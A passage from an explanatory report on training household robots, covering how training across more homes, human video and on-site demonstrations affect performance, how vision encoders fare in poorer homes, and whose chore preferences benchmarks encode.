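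A fairer comparison used the cheap robot for both sets of training data and tested how well the models predicted whether recorded grasps had worked. On grasps from homes, the home-trained model was right 73% of the time and the laboratory-trained model 56%. On grasps from the laboratory, both were right about 71% of the time. The comparison involved no new grasping, but it suggests that home data helps even when the robot stays the same.

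### How many places does a robot need?

In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), Lin, Hu and colleagues measured how performance changes as the number of training places grows. They used handheld grippers to record demonstrations in 32 places, each with its own objects. Tasks included pouring from a bottle, with its cap on, into a mug and putting a computer mouse on its pad. They trained models on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or all 32 places, and tested each model in eight new places with new objects. Testers scored every step, and a perfect performance earned 1.

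For the mouse task, the shortfall from a perfect score roughly follows a power law:

1 − score ≈ 1.26 × n^(−0.68)

Doubling *n*, the number of training places, multiplies the shortfall by 2^(−0.68), or about 0.62, so each doubling removes about 38% of it. The first few places therefore help most, and further improvements need many more. The score was 0.39 with four places, 0.79 with 16 and 0.92 with 32. The researchers extended the curve to predict that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 places, each with its own objects, but they didn't test this.

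The formula is only a rough guide. It is based on six data points and gives a score below zero for a single training place. It also assumes that the shortfall can shrink to zero if the robot trains in enough places, which would be false if some homes contained things the robot could not physically handle.

Collecting demonstrations in more places helped more than collecting more in each place. With about 450 demonstrations in total, the score on the mouse task was 0.39 when they came from four places and 0.85 when they came from 32, with only about 14 from each.

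Some of that gain came from the objects, because every new place also had a new mouse and pad. The researchers also ran a version that used the same objects everywhere, including in the tests. Spreading about 420 demonstrations over 32 places instead of four raised the mouse score only from 0.60 to 0.65, but it raised the pouring score from 0.50 to 0.80. The benefit of training in more places, as opposed to with more objects, seems to depend on the task.

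Thirty-two places were enough only because the model's vision encoder, DINOv2, had been trained on a huge collection of images before the model was trained on any demonstrations. On the pouring task, a model with that encoder scored 0.90, while the same network without the earlier training scored 0.03. Gaps in the image collection could therefore still matter, however many rooms a robot team visits.

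The 32 places also weren't a random sample of rooms. The tracking software loses the gripper's position in dark areas and in front of blank walls, so the researchers advise choosing places with plenty of visual detail, or adding objects and textures. This makes dim, nearly bare rooms harder to include in the dataset, as they are in the paid filming of chores.

### Variety within one building

The same pattern appears in a model that learns many tasks. In *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) drew three training sets from AgiBot World, each a tenth of the whole. The first covered only a tenth of the scenes, the second covered the tenth of the tasks most relevant to the test, and the third took a tenth of the recordings of every task. The models trained on these sets then all practised the same four test tasks, including folding shorts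 and making a sandwich.

| Training before practice | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.28 |
| A tenth of the scenes | 0.33 |
| The most relevant tenth of the tasks | 0.36 |
| A tenth of the recordings of every task | 0.46 |
| The whole dataset | 0.58 |

Earlier training on the widest mix improved results by 0.18 compared with no earlier training, while the same amount of data from few scenes improved them by 0.05. In tests with unfamiliar objects and surroundings, the widest mix beat the set with few scenes by 0.13 and the set with few tasks by 0.08, so limiting scenes did more harm than limiting tasks.

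AgiBot built its mock rooms in a single facility, so this is evidence that variety helps even when one company arranges all of it. The experiment doesn't show how far the benefit extends. A robot trained in a hundred rooms furnished by the same staff may still be unprepared for a kitchen unlike any they would think to build.

Variety among the people giving demonstrations is less clearly useful. When two operators make the same movement at different speeds, the model gets conflicting examples of what to do in the next second. Shi and colleagues evened out the speeds while keeping the different paths that operators took. This raised the average score from 0.46 to 0.53, about the same gain as using 2.5 times more data in the first round of training. The result suggests that a company can remove some unhelpful variation without making everyone do a chore the same way.

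A varied dataset can even make a model worse. Shi and colleagues point out that OpenVLA, a VLA from 2024, performed better after DROID was removed from its training data, even though DROID has more scenes than most other robot datasets.

### A hundred homes, then three more

These experiments mostly used tabletop tasks. Black and colleagues ran a similar test on whole chores with the model π0.5. They trained versions of it on mobile-robot recordings from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, giving each version the same number of distinct examples. Then they had the robots put away dishes, kitchen items and laundry, and make a bed, in mock rooms that weren't in the training data.

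The average score generally rose with the number of training locations. With 104 locations, the model did about as well as one trained on recordings from the test rooms, so most of its remaining mistakes there probably had little to do with the rooms being unfamiliar.

Even the version with three locations had first learned from other robots, including arms fixed to surfaces in a wide range of homes, so the experiment does not show that about a hundred homes are enough. When the researchers left out that earlier training, the model with 104 locations did much worse, and so did the one trained on the test rooms.

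More locations also helped less with unfamiliar kinds of object. In one test, the robot had to pick out the item someone named. With more locations, its success rose faster for new examples of familiar things, such as cups and scissors, than for things missing from its robot data, such as a funnel or a pill bottle. Homes with many unfamiliar things might therefore benefit later than others as a company adds more locations of the usual kind.

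The final test took place in three real homes. The robots tried each task ten times and scored about as well as in the mock rooms. Some problems persisted, including unfamiliar drawer handles and cabinets that were physically hard to open. More recordings may solve the problem with handles, but the cabinets may require a different gripper. Outsiders don't know where any of the homes are, so they can't tell how far the test homes were from the training homes or how much they differed in style.

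### More hours from the same number of homes

To train a model called RDT2, researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing collected more than 10,000 hours of demonstrations, which people recorded with handheld grippers in over 100 households (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026, *RDT2*). That is about 25 times as many hours as π0.5 had from mobile robots, from a similar number of homes. Without further training, the model could control robot arms that were not in its training data to pick up a named object, wipe a table or press a button.

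These tests took place in three laboratory scenes with constant lighting, which made the results easier to reproduce. But the team trained the model in homes and tested it in a laboratory, while a buyer would want to know how well it works in a home. The researchers say the success rate was not high.

Two models that had learned from about a hundred homes or more still lost around half of their score in an unseen scene, even after extra training on the chore being tested. When clearing a table, RDT2 completed 58% of the steps on average, but 33% in an unseen scene. π0.5, which the team trained on the same chore, fell from 39% to 17%.

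Liu and colleagues also fitted a formula to the model's training error:

error = 2.11 + A ÷ N^0.44 + 179 ÷ D^0.225

*N* is the size of the model, *D* is the amount of data it has processed, and *A* is a constant. Doubling *D* shrinks the last term by about 14%. *D* isn't the number of homes, although the formula resembles the power law for places. The model drew on recordings from the whole dataset throughout training, so a company can't use the curve to decide whether its next thousand hours should come from the same hundred homes or from a hundred new ones. The formula also describes errors in predicting movements, which aren't the same as failures at chores.

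In February 2026, Nvidia reported a 54-point gain from pretraining a robot hand's model on first-person video. That gain is similarly hard to interpret because the video added hours, people and places at once, and the comparison can't separate their effects.

### When does video of people help a robot?

If video from many homes could replace robot demonstrations, companies could cover far more kinds of household. *EgoVerse* (Punamiya, Kareer and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this idea. Its dataset has 1,362 hours of first-person video from 2,087 people in 240 scenes. That is nearly nine people per scene on average, so many of them must have filmed in shared spaces rather than in their own homes.

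The robot tests used only a small part of the dataset. Four universities in the United States and Switzerland, among others, recorded 75 hours of six set tasks under shared rules. The robot experiments used none of the other 94%, which came from two companies and covers nearly 2,000 tasks. The results therefore don't show whether a robot can learn from recordings of thousands of strangers doing whatever chores they like.

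Laboratories tried the method on three different robots. For each task, they supplemented the robot demonstrations with eight hours of varied video and two hours of aligned video, which shows a person doing the robot's task in the same scene with the same objects. The combination improved performance by up to 30%, both in familiar settings and with new objects and tables.

Neither eight hours of varied video nor the aligned video brought a significant improvement on its own. Combining two hours of each helped, and combining eight hours of varied video with two of aligned video helped more. The researchers think the aligned video gives the model a common reference point, from which it can work out how other people's movements relate to the robot's.

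A company that buys cheap video of kitchens in dozens of countries therefore still needs people to film beside the robot, or at least in the robot's surroundings. If they film only in the company's laboratory, the model has to connect every other kitchen to that one room. Nobody has tested whether this works less well for kitchens that look less like the laboratory.

One robot got worse at packing groceries after the researchers added the video. People in the video opened the bag with both hands and then put the food in, while the robot's operators had used one gripper to hold the bag open and the other to fill it. The researchers suspect that the two methods conflicted. Households also do the same chore differently, so combining their videos could cause similar conflicts unless the model can identify which method applies.

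Punamiya and colleagues also varied the number of training scenes from one to 16 for two tasks, folding a T-shirt and putting a cup on a saucer. The model made smaller errors in unseen scenes when it was trained on more scenes. Once it had a moderate amount of footage, adding scenes helped more than adding footage of the same scenes.

That experiment didn't use a robot. The model predicted people's next hand movements from recordings, and the researchers measured the average squared distance between the predicted and actual movements. Such errors can be a poor guide to how well a robot will perform. When Lin and colleagues compared two ways of training their pouring model, the one with the lower prediction error (0.0049 against 0.006) scored 0.72 on a real robot, while the other scored 0.90. The EgoVerse result fits the robot experiments on varied places, but it's much weaker evidence.

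### Teaching the robot on site

A robot can also learn in the home where it will work. Shafiullah, Rai and colleagues tried this with Dobb-E, a system described in *On Bringing Robots Home* (2023). They recorded 13 hours of chores in 22 New York homes, using a cheap handheld gripper with an iPhone attached, and trained a vision encoder on the footage. In a new home, someone demonstrates a task with the same tool for about five minutes, and the model takes another 15 minutes to adapt.

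The team tested Dobb-E on 109 tasks in ten homes in and around New York City, and it succeeded 81% of the time. Each task took five minutes to demonstrate, for an average of just under an hour per home. The tasks were short, such as opening a door or moving an object, so a family that wanted help with a whole evening's housework would have to demonstrate many of them.

Several of the same researchers later tried to avoid having to collect demonstrations in each new home. In *Robot Utility Models* (2024), Etukuru, Naka and colleagues trained a separate model for each of five tasks, including opening drawers and picking up paper bags. They used about 1,000 demonstrations per task, from around 40 places. The robots succeeded about 90% of the time in new places, without any demonstrations from those places. That figure includes second attempts, because another AI model checked the result and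 had the robot try again if it failed.

In Lin and colleagues' study, four people spent one afternoon recording enough demonstrations for two new tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger, and the robots then succeeded about 90% of the time in new places. If an afternoon is four hours, that's roughly 16 hours of work, or eight per task. Demonstrating one task for five minutes in each customer's home would also take eight hours for 96 homes. A company with thousands of similar customers would therefore save labour by training one general model, even if it had to collect several times as many demonstrations as the study did.

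For a type of home with few customers, however, local teaching could be practical. If only 20 buyers cook on the floor, five minutes of teaching in each home takes less than two hours in total, while a general model for floor-level kitchens still needs a full set of recordings. But local teaching shifts the work to the households, or to a technician who has to visit, and someone needs a suitable tool and a computer to train the model.

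A model can do well on average and still need this kind of help in a particular home. Lin and colleagues' pouring model succeeded in 85% of its attempts across eight test places, but in one of them it succeeded in only two out of five. With so few attempts, that could be bad luck. Still, someone living there would benefit more from a few extra local demonstrations than from a better average elsewhere.

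Dobb-E's results don't show how well five minutes of teaching works in a home very different from those in the first round of training. The encoder had already been trained on data from New York apartments before the tests in ten homes. Five minutes of teaching might work less well in a house with mud walls and a clay stove.

### How new were the new homes?

All of these researchers describe their test settings as new or unseen, but they mean quite different things by it.

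| Work | Where the training data came from | Where the robots faced something new |
|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | Six homes | Three Airbnb homes |
| Lin and colleagues | 32 places per task | Eight other places |
| Black and colleagues | About 100 homes, plus other data | Mock rooms and three real homes |
| Shi and colleagues | Mock rooms in one facility | Changed objects and surroundings |
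| Liu and colleagues | Over 100 households | Three laboratory scenes |
| Punamiya and colleagues | Scenes set up by university laboratories | New objects and an unfamiliar table |
| Dobb-E | 22 homes in New York | Ten homes in and around New York |
| Robot Utility Models | About 40 places | Homes and other places, including in New York, Jersey City and Pittsburgh |

Only the last two name their test cities, which are all in the north-eastern United States. The other test homes could have been further from the training homes, but researchers usually test where they can easily take a robot. Most of the new homes were probably in the same city as the training homes or in a similar one.

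This limits what the power law can predict. Suppose a team picks its training homes at random from some group, and a share *p* of that group cooks on a floor-level stove. The chance that *n* training homes include at least one such stove is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each recruited home has a 2% chance of having a particular feature, such as a floor-level stove, a hundred homes will include at least one with it about 87% of the time. This is one reason adding homes helps with the less common ones too. If the chance per home is 0.1%, that figure falls to under 10%. If the team recruits only households with fitted kitchens, even the 1,191 places needed according to Lin and colleagues' curve would not include a floor-level stove.

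## What do the vision studies predict for robots in unfamiliar homes?

The vision studies suggest that robots will miss objects or pick up the wrong ones more often in poorer homes than in richer ones, but they don't show how much more often. No published trial appears to have compared the same robot in homes in different countries or at different income levels, so any prediction has to draw on tests of photographs, simulated robots and a few real robots.

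The gap carries over to robots only if they use encoders like those that did badly on photographs of poorer homes, the weakness survives robot training, and recognition errors make chores fail. Researchers have documented the encoders well, but the evidence on robot training is mixed, and hardly anyone has measured how recognition errors affect chores.

### Where robots get their vision encoders

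Several well-known VLAs contain a version of SigLIP, including π0.5 and SmolVLA, a small open model (Zeng and She, 2026, *Encoder Winners Do Not Reliably Transfer Across VLA Backbone Scale*). OpenVLA combines SigLIP with DINOv2, an encoder that learned from images without captions. Developers usually keep the encoder that comes with an existing vision-language model without testing alternatives. π0.5 got its encoder from Google's PaliGemma, and a π0.5-based design in *What Transfers from Judging Grasps?* (2026) still uses SigLIP.

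The robots' encoders belong to the same family as those in the photograph tests but are different models. Pouget and colleagues measured the 32.5-point gap between rich and poor homes using versions of SigLIP they trained themselves. The version in π0.5 also learned from web images and captions, so it probably has a similar gap. Researchers could check this without a robot by testing the encoder on Dollar Street before and after robot training.

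Robot training also uses web photographs. Driess and colleagues mixed robot demonstrations with captioned photographs from COCO, a collection from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and with VQAv2, a set of questions about COCO photographs. π0.5's training also included COCO and VQAv2. DeVries and colleagues mapped the COCO photographs that had location data and found that most came from Europe and North America. Driess and colleagues also added pictures of indoor scenes and household objects, but say only that these came from the web.

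### What robot training keeps and what it erases

Robot training overwrites much of what a model learned from the web. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues, 2026) compared the vision-language model PaliGemma with two robot models built from it. PaliGemma correctly answered 53.8% of the questions about images in the VQAv2 benchmark. π0-FAST answered 9.9% correctly and π0.5 answered 8.2%, even though π0.5's training had included VQAv2.

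Those scores probably exaggerate how much visual knowledge the models lost, because a model that can no longer write a proper answer will fail even if it recognizes what is in the image. π0.5's captions were mostly fragments, but some still contained words that fit the image, such as "Kitchen pan".

Aissi and colleagues recovered much of the lost ability by blending the original model with the robot model. In its simplest form, the blend is:

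merged model = original + α × (robot model − original)

α sets how much of the difference between the original model and the robot model is kept, so 0 gives the original and 1 gives the robot model. Using a single α for the whole model didn't work, since even a value of 0.9 cut π0-FAST's success rates on three sets of simulated tasks from 70–88% to 5–17%. The team then divided the difference into many components and fitted a separate α for each. The merged version of π0.5 answered 48.7% of the questions and still succeeded at about 90% of the simulated tasks. Restoring a robot's web knowledge might help it recognise more of a poor family's belongings, but that knowledge would still have its original gaps.

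Robot training preserves some kinds of knowledge better than others. In *Don't Blind Your VLA*, Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues (2025) designed a simulated test where a robot had to put a carrot on the board showing a named colour, shape or symbol. They compared OpenVLA with the vision-language model it was built from.

| What the boards showed | Original model | OpenVLA, after robot training |
|---|---|---|
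| Colours | 69% | 69% |
| Shapes | 59% | 40% |
| Laundry-care symbols | 37% | 30% |
| Weather icons | 62% | 32% |
| Public-information signs | 62% | 24% |

The original model answered a question about a picture, while the robot models had to move the carrot, so the two columns aren't strictly comparable. But difficulty moving the carrot can't explain the whole drop, because OpenVLA did as well as the original model on colours.

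Kachaev and colleagues suspect that models forget subjects missing from robot data and keep those that help with the robot's tasks, such as colour. Web images are less likely to teach a model what a clay water jar is, and if the same pattern applies to household objects, robot training is also more likely to erase what little the model learned. This is only a guess, since the test used symbols rather than household objects.

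Developers can't solve the problem by freezing the encoder. When Kachaev and colleagues froze OpenVLA's encoder, the model succeeded in at most 5% of simulated trials. In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) froze PaliGemma's encoder, and success on another simulated test fell from 55% to 13%. When they trained a different model's encoder on real robot recordings before freezing it, success rose from 28% to 46%. Encoders need to learn from robot recordings, so the homes in those recordings can affect what a robot recognises as well as how it moves.

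*Enhancing Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations* (2025) describes one compromise, in which the encoder stays partly frozen. Kachaev and colleagues used another, a training method that keeps the middle of the model close to a separate vision model. This method raised OpenVLA's score on colours to 82% and on shapes to 48%, but its score on traffic signs stayed below 30%. If household objects followed the same pattern, the method would help least with the rarest ones.

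The method worked better when it protected the layers that combine images with words than when it protected the encoder. Much of the damage may therefore happen in the layers after the encoder, where a Dollar Street test of the encoder alone would miss it.

### When a web model's bias reached a robot's actions

Hundt, Agnew and colleagues (2022), in *Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes*, showed that bias in a model trained on web data can change what a robot does. They tested a published method for controlling a robot arm, which used an unmodified CLIP model to help match instructions to objects. In a simulator, they placed two cubes covered with passport-style photographs of people in front of the arm and gave it commands such as "pack the doctor block in the brown box". They ran 1.3 million trials with 62 commands.

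Across all commands, the arm packed cubes showing Black women 37.5% of the time, compared with about 49% for white men and Asian men. It chose Black men about 10% more often when the command used the word "criminal" than when it used "person", and it was less likely to choose women of any ethnicity for "doctor". Nothing in the photographs showed who was a doctor or a criminal. The virtual gripper could pick up any cube perfectly, so grasping errors can't explain the differences.

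There is a right answer when a robot looks for soap, but not when it is asked to pick out a doctor by face, so better training could correct its mistakes about household objects. Hundt and colleagues also tested only one method, entirely in simulation, and its CLIP model was not changed during robot training. Most current VLAs retrain their encoders, which could weaken or strengthen an inherited bias. The experiment is good evidence that bias can pass from a web model to a robot's choice of object, but it can't be used to estimate how often a robot will fail to find a family's soap.

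### Finding an object is only part of a chore

To do anything with an object, a robot has to find it, choose a way to handle it and carry out the movement:

P(success) = P(finds the object) × P(chooses suitable handling, having found it) × P(movement works, given suitable handling)

The recognition studies are mostly relevant to whether a robot can find objects in an unfamiliar home. They are also somewhat relevant to how it handles them, because a robot that mistakes charcoal for rubbish may throw it away. But a robot can recognise a clay pot and still grip it hard enough to crack it.

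Even video contains little direct information about force, according to the review *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026). In one experiment it describes, researchers trained a robot in simulation to handle cloth. The real robot succeeded at the easiest task about 90% of the time, but at diagonal folding only about 40%. It could see the cloth and make roughly the right movements, but it had not learned how real cloth behaves.

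Finding an object in a room also differs from naming it in a photograph. In most of the photograph tests, a model has one picture and many possible names. A robot that someone has asked for soap has one name and several things in view. A model like CLIP would then compare that one name with each object in turn:

object to fetch = the object *i* with the largest xᵢ · t(soap)

Suppose a model scores a bar of soap 0.28 against "cheese" and 0.24 against "soap". The model would label it cheese. But a robot asked for the soap would still choose correctly if the only other things by the basin were a comb and a cup, which score 0.15 and 0.12 against "soap". If there were also a plastic bottle that scored 0.26 against "soap", the robot would pick the bottle instead.

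A 30-point gap in naming therefore needn't mean 30 more failures in every hundred attempts to fetch something. But when Nwatu and colleagues had CLIP pick out the photographs that best matched a label, a task closer to fetching, it still did worse on photographs from poorer homes.

A robot may also give too little weight to an object's name. Driess and colleagues acknowledge that their model sometimes ignores instructions, probably because of correlations in its training data. If the demonstrations nearly always show people picking up a sponge beside a sink, a robot might reach for whatever is beside the sink. In a home arranged like the training homes, that would often be the object it was asked for.

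### How small differences add up

Most chores involve several objects, so a small difference in the chance of finding each one can become a large difference in the chance of finishing the chore. Suppose a robot has to find five objects and never fails at anything else. If it finds each one with probability *p*, it finds all five with probability p⁵. One retry per object, if independent of the first attempt, raises the chance of finding each object to 1 − (1 − p)². This calculation doesn't use data from a robot trial.

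| Chance of finding each object | All five, without retries | All five, with one independent retry each |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 99% |
| 85% | 44% | 89% |

Without retries, a ten-point difference per object becomes a 33-point difference for the chore. Independent retries bring it back to about ten points.

A robot's retries are unlikely to be independent when its model doesn't recognise an object. A second look may well succeed if the robot's arm blocked the camera the first time, but a model that mistook soap for cheese will probably make the same mistake again.

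Suppose that in the home where the robot finds 85% of objects, it misses 10% because it can never recognise them and another 5% by chance. One retry would then raise the chance of finding all five objects from 44% to only 58%, and unlimited retries would raise it to 59%.

The failures may also cluster in certain homes. If the robot finds 95% of objects in half of the homes and 75% in the other half, the average is still 85%. Without retries, it would complete the chore 77% of the time in the first group and 24% of the time in the second.

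The example is harsh in counting a chore as a failure if a single object is missing. A family might not mind if the robot put only four of five cups in the sink, but they would if it packed a child's bag without the asthma inhaler.

### Failures that photographs can't reveal

Some of the likeliest problems have little to do with naming objects. The table lists predictions, not results from trials.

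| In the home | What might go wrong |
|---|---|
| Charcoal stove | The robot sees no flame or control knob, treats the stove as off and puts a plastic bowl on it |
| Bucket bath | The robot recognises the bucket but can't carry it when full, or makes the water too hot |
| Floor-level kitchen | The robot can't lift a hot pot safely from that height, or its base gets in the cook's way |
| Dim light | The images are too dark or blurred to guide a moving gripper |
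| Narrow passages | The robot doesn't fit, or nobody can get past it |
| Power cuts | The robot can't recharge, or its remote operator loses the connection |

A robot could still fail in these homes even if its model labelled every object correctly. It might recognise a bucket but be unable to lift the 15 litres of water inside, which weigh 15 kilograms. Driess and colleagues' robots already pick clothes up off the floor, so reaching down isn't an obstacle in itself, but a mistake with a pot of boiling rice can do much more harm than a mistake with a shirt.

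The photograph tests include dim light, and Gustafson and colleagues linked it to mistakes in poorer homes. But a photographer can hold the camera still, use a flash or come back at noon, while a robot may have to work after sunset with a camera that moves with its wrist.

Power cuts may matter most for robots that rely on remote operators. NEO, for example, could lose its operator in the middle of a chore if a cut turned off the home's router.

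Several of these predictions are safer than the ones about recognition, because they depend on physical weights and dimensions rather than on how a model generalises. A robot 70 centimetres wide won't fit through a 60-centimetre gap, however good its encoder is. These predictions also apply beyond poor homes, since many expensive flats in old buildings have narrow corridors.

### Reasons the gap may not carry over

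The gap in recognition could well be smaller for robots than in tests on photographs. A robot can move closer, look from another side or use the camera on its wrist. It can also make many movements without being able to name the objects involved. To wipe a table, for example, it has to find the edges and avoid knocking things off.

Zeng and She's results fit this argument, but only weakly. They attached different encoders to π0.5 and measured errors in its predicted movements. On one set of simulated tasks, DINOv2, which learned without captions, had a slightly lower average error than SigLIP (0.0256 against 0.0267). But SigLIP did better when SmolVLA replaced π0.5, and they didn't test whether the robots completed the tasks.

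A model's general skill with pictures is also a poor guide to how well it controls a robot. Zhang and colleagues built robot models from nine vision-language models and tested them on three simulated benchmarks. The vision-language models that were better at answering questions about pictures tended to produce better robot models on only one benchmark. On another, the smallest model did best. Aissi and colleagues' merged version of π0.5 answered about six times as many questions correctly as the ordinary version, but did no better at simulated tasks.

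The recognition gap needn't be permanent, since retraining an ordinary vision model on the Dollar Street dataset largely closed it. Robots can also adapt, as Dobb-E did with a few minutes of local demonstrations per task.

These are good reasons to expect a small gap for routine movements with ordinary objects. They are less convincing when someone asks for an unusual object by name, because a closer look doesn't help much if the model never learned what a calabash is. Robot experiments suggest the same. Driess and colleagues found web data particularly important when a robot had to put unfamiliar objects in a drawer, and π0.5 had trouble with such objects when it trained without web data.

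Skill with pictures went with better robot performance on only one of the three benchmarks, Calvin. Zhang and colleagues trained the robots in three of Calvin's simulated settings and tested them in a fourth, so it is arguably the closest of the benchmarks to a move into an unfamiliar home. With only nine models, the pattern could be a coincidence, but it is a reason not to dismiss the recognition studies on the basis of results from familiar tasks.

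Adapting a robot depends on somebody noticing the problem and recording new demonstrations. A company will hear about failures mainly from its customers. If few of them cook on charcoal, the company may take a long time to learn that its robots can't tell when a charcoal stove is hot.

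## Whose idea of good housework do robots learn?

Robots mostly learn the habits of the people who choose, demonstrate and describe the chores, and those people seldom live in the homes where the robots will work. When a robot does a chore in a way the family dislikes, the company may find that harder to notice than a failure, because the robot's records list the chore as completed even if the family has to redo it.

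People's preferences can shape a robot's housework when developers choose which chores to train and test, and when demonstrators do those chores in their own way or to a company's standard. The language model that plans the robot's actions also has to fill in any details an instruction leaves out. Most of the evidence comes from surveys, simulators and pictures, with very few tests on real robots.

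### Which chores make the list

Developers usually guess which chores people want help with, but Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,461 people in the United States to choose activities for *BEHAVIOR-1K*, a set of simulated activities for testing robots. They ran the survey on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Respondents rated from 1 to 10 how much they wanted a robot to do an activity for them, and each of 2,090 activities received 50 ratings. Tedious jobs such as scrubbing the bathroom floor scored highest, and recreation such as playing games scored lowest. The final set has 1,000 activities, made up of the 909 rated highest and 91 from an earlier benchmark.

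The survey is better than guesswork, but it records what one group of Americans wants. About three-quarters of the respondents were white, 55.5% were men, and most had incomes between $30,000 and $150,000. Only 5.7% reported a disability, although disabled and older people are among those who might benefit most from a household robot.

The researchers had also shortened the list before anyone voted. They started with activities from American, European and multinational surveys of how people spend their time, and added the titles of how-to articles on wikiHow. Then they removed whatever their simulator couldn't handle, including steaming clothes, sweetening food and anything that involved other people or live animals. Respondents therefore couldn't ask for help with tasks such as bathing an elderly parent or feeding chickens.

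Ranking chores by their average rating can also leave out chores that matter only to a minority of households. Suppose one household in ten cooks on charcoal and gives "clear out the ash" a 10, while the other nine give it a 1. The average is 1.9, far below the survey's overall average of 5.16, so the chore would probably not make the list. A worldwide survey that averaged everyone's ratings would have the same problem. Developers could avoid it by taking the most wanted chores from each group of households.

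wikiHow also influenced how the benchmark defines each chore. Crowdworkers collected five of its articles per activity, and the researchers used them to list the objects that the activity might need. A family that scours its pots with ash would find its method in the benchmark only if the articles mentioned it.

### Where do things belong?

Staged demonstrations are weak evidence of how people run their own homes, so some researchers ask people about their preferences instead. Kant, Ramachandran and colleagues (2022) recruited 372 people on Mechanical Turk for *Housekeep*, a simulated test of tidying. Each person saw an object and a room, and sorted the room's surfaces and furniture into places where the object belongs, places where people leave it in a messy house, and places where it would never be. Ten people judged each combination of 268 kinds of object and 17 kinds of room.

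The researchers measured agreement with a statistic called Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 0 means people agreed no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agreed. About 90% of the data showed fair to moderate agreement, which usually means a kappa between about 0.2 and 0.6. These figures overstate the agreement, because the researchers calculated them after dropping the two of every ten answers that agreed least with the rest. People agreed more about tools and stationery than about fruit, medicine and packaged food.

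*Housekeep* counts a place as correct if more than half of the annotators chose it, so four in ten may disagree with a "correct" placement. If six in ten people approve of each of five placements, and their views on different objects are unrelated, only about 8% will approve of all five. Kant and colleagues also report the share of annotators who agree with each placement, which at least shows how divided people are.

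The test leaves out some of the most disputed objects. When the software sets up a house, it keeps only objects with at least one majority-approved place there. If people disagree so much about where medicine goes that no place in the house has majority approval, the robot isn't tested on it, even though in a real home it should ask where to put it.

### Two families and one average

Two families can disagree about where an object belongs because they sort by different principles. For example, the Ahmeds and the Bergs might each have the same five items and two shelves. The Ahmeds sort by use, keeping everything for tea on the upper shelf and everything for rice on the lower one. The Bergs sort by kind, keeping crockery on the upper shelf and food on the lower one.

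| Item | The Ahmeds | The Bergs |
|---|---|---|
| Teapot | Upper | Upper |
| Tea | Upper | Lower |
| Sugar | Upper | Lower |
| Rice | Lower | Lower |
| Rice bowl | Lower | Upper |

A robot trained equally on both families will put the teapot and the rice in the right place. For the other three items, its training data is evenly split. If it chooses a shelf at random for each, it will get an average of 3.5 out of 5 items right in either home, but it will reproduce each family's full arrangement only one time in eight. The other six times, it will produce an arrangement that neither family uses, perhaps with the tea on a shelf above the sugar.

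A robot trained to minimise squared error could even aim for a height where there is no shelf. If the shelves are at 100 and 160 centimetres, the prediction with the smallest average squared error is 130 centimetres. Models such as π0.5 can avoid this because their training methods can represent two separate options, but they still can't determine which option is right for a particular family.

One example could be enough for a robot that knows both systems. If Mrs Ahmed puts the tea on the upper shelf, the robot can work out where the sugar and the rice bowl go, and place all five items correctly.

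*TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that learns where to put a person's belongings from a few typed examples, such as yellow shirts in the drawer and dark purple shirts in the closet. A language model summarises the examples as a rule, in this case that light clothes go in the drawer and dark clothes in the closet. The robot then drives up to each object on the floor, uses CLIP to decide which of the rule's categories it belongs to, and puts it away. The robot can learn in the same way whether to place things gently or toss them.

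The researchers tested the rules on 96 written scenarios set in living rooms, bedrooms, kitchens and pantries. Each scenario had two to five places to put objects, with two examples for each place. The language model chose the place that matched the scenario's preferences for 91.2% of new objects. In tests with a real robot, TidyBot put away 85.0% of objects correctly. The language model was a version of GPT-3, which is very old by 2026 standards, so a current model would probably infer the rules better.

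These results suggest that a robot could quickly learn a household's system for putting things away. But in every scenario, the examples fit an underlying preference, while a real family may keep some things in places that follow no rule. The robot also depends on CLIP, which recognises objects less accurately in poorer homes. A few broad categories are easier to tell apart than hundreds of names, but a correct rule about cooking pots won't help if the robot mistakes the family's clay pot for a flowerpot.

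### The words in the instructions

A family can pass on its preferences only if the robot understands the family's wording. *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets* (Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues, 2026) compares the written instructions in five datasets that developers use to train or test VLAs with those in other collections, including ALFRED, a set of household instructions written with more attention to language.

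| Dataset | Sentences | Different sentences | Different words |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | Over 3.7 million | 577 | 49 |
| Language Table | Over 7 million | 127,370 | 928 |
| Bridge Data | Over 864,000 | 11,693 | 1,189 |
| TacoPlay | 214,000 | 403 | 74 |
| LIBERO | Over 6,500 | 112 | 79 |
| ALFRED, for comparison | Over 162,000 | 126,005 | 2,627 |

Some repetition is unavoidable because a robot needs many recordings of the same task, but the vocabulary is also narrow. RT-1's 49 words include "coke", "pepsi", "redbull" and "7up", but not "plate", "cup" or "towel".

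Wanna and colleagues measured repetition and didn't count languages, but they describe Bridge Data as mainly English. RT-1's words are all English words or brand names. Bridge Data does include some words from other food cultures. One instruction is to "put the kadai on the stove" (a kadai is a deep South Asian cooking pan), and others use "brinjal" for aubergine. However, the Bridge Data team recorded largely in toy kitchens, so the places are less varied than the labels, and a robot could learn the word "kadai" from this data without seeing anyone cook in one.

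The grammar missing from the robot instructions may matter more than the missing words. People often state preferences as exceptions and conditions, such as "don't put the wooden spoons in the dishwasher" or "if the baby is asleep, leave the vacuuming". Negations and conditionals each appear in fewer than 2% of the instructions, so a robot trained on them gets almost no practice at connecting "don't" with leaving something alone.

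A separate planning model could make up for some of this by using language modeling to turn the family's request into simple steps before the robot acts. "Don't put the wooden spoons in the dishwasher" might become "put the wooden spoon in the sink". Wanna and colleagues accept that conditionals may matter less in such a system. A language model could also translate from Tamil or Swahili. But the planning model then has to keep track of the exception and detect when it applies.

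### When nobody mentions the rule

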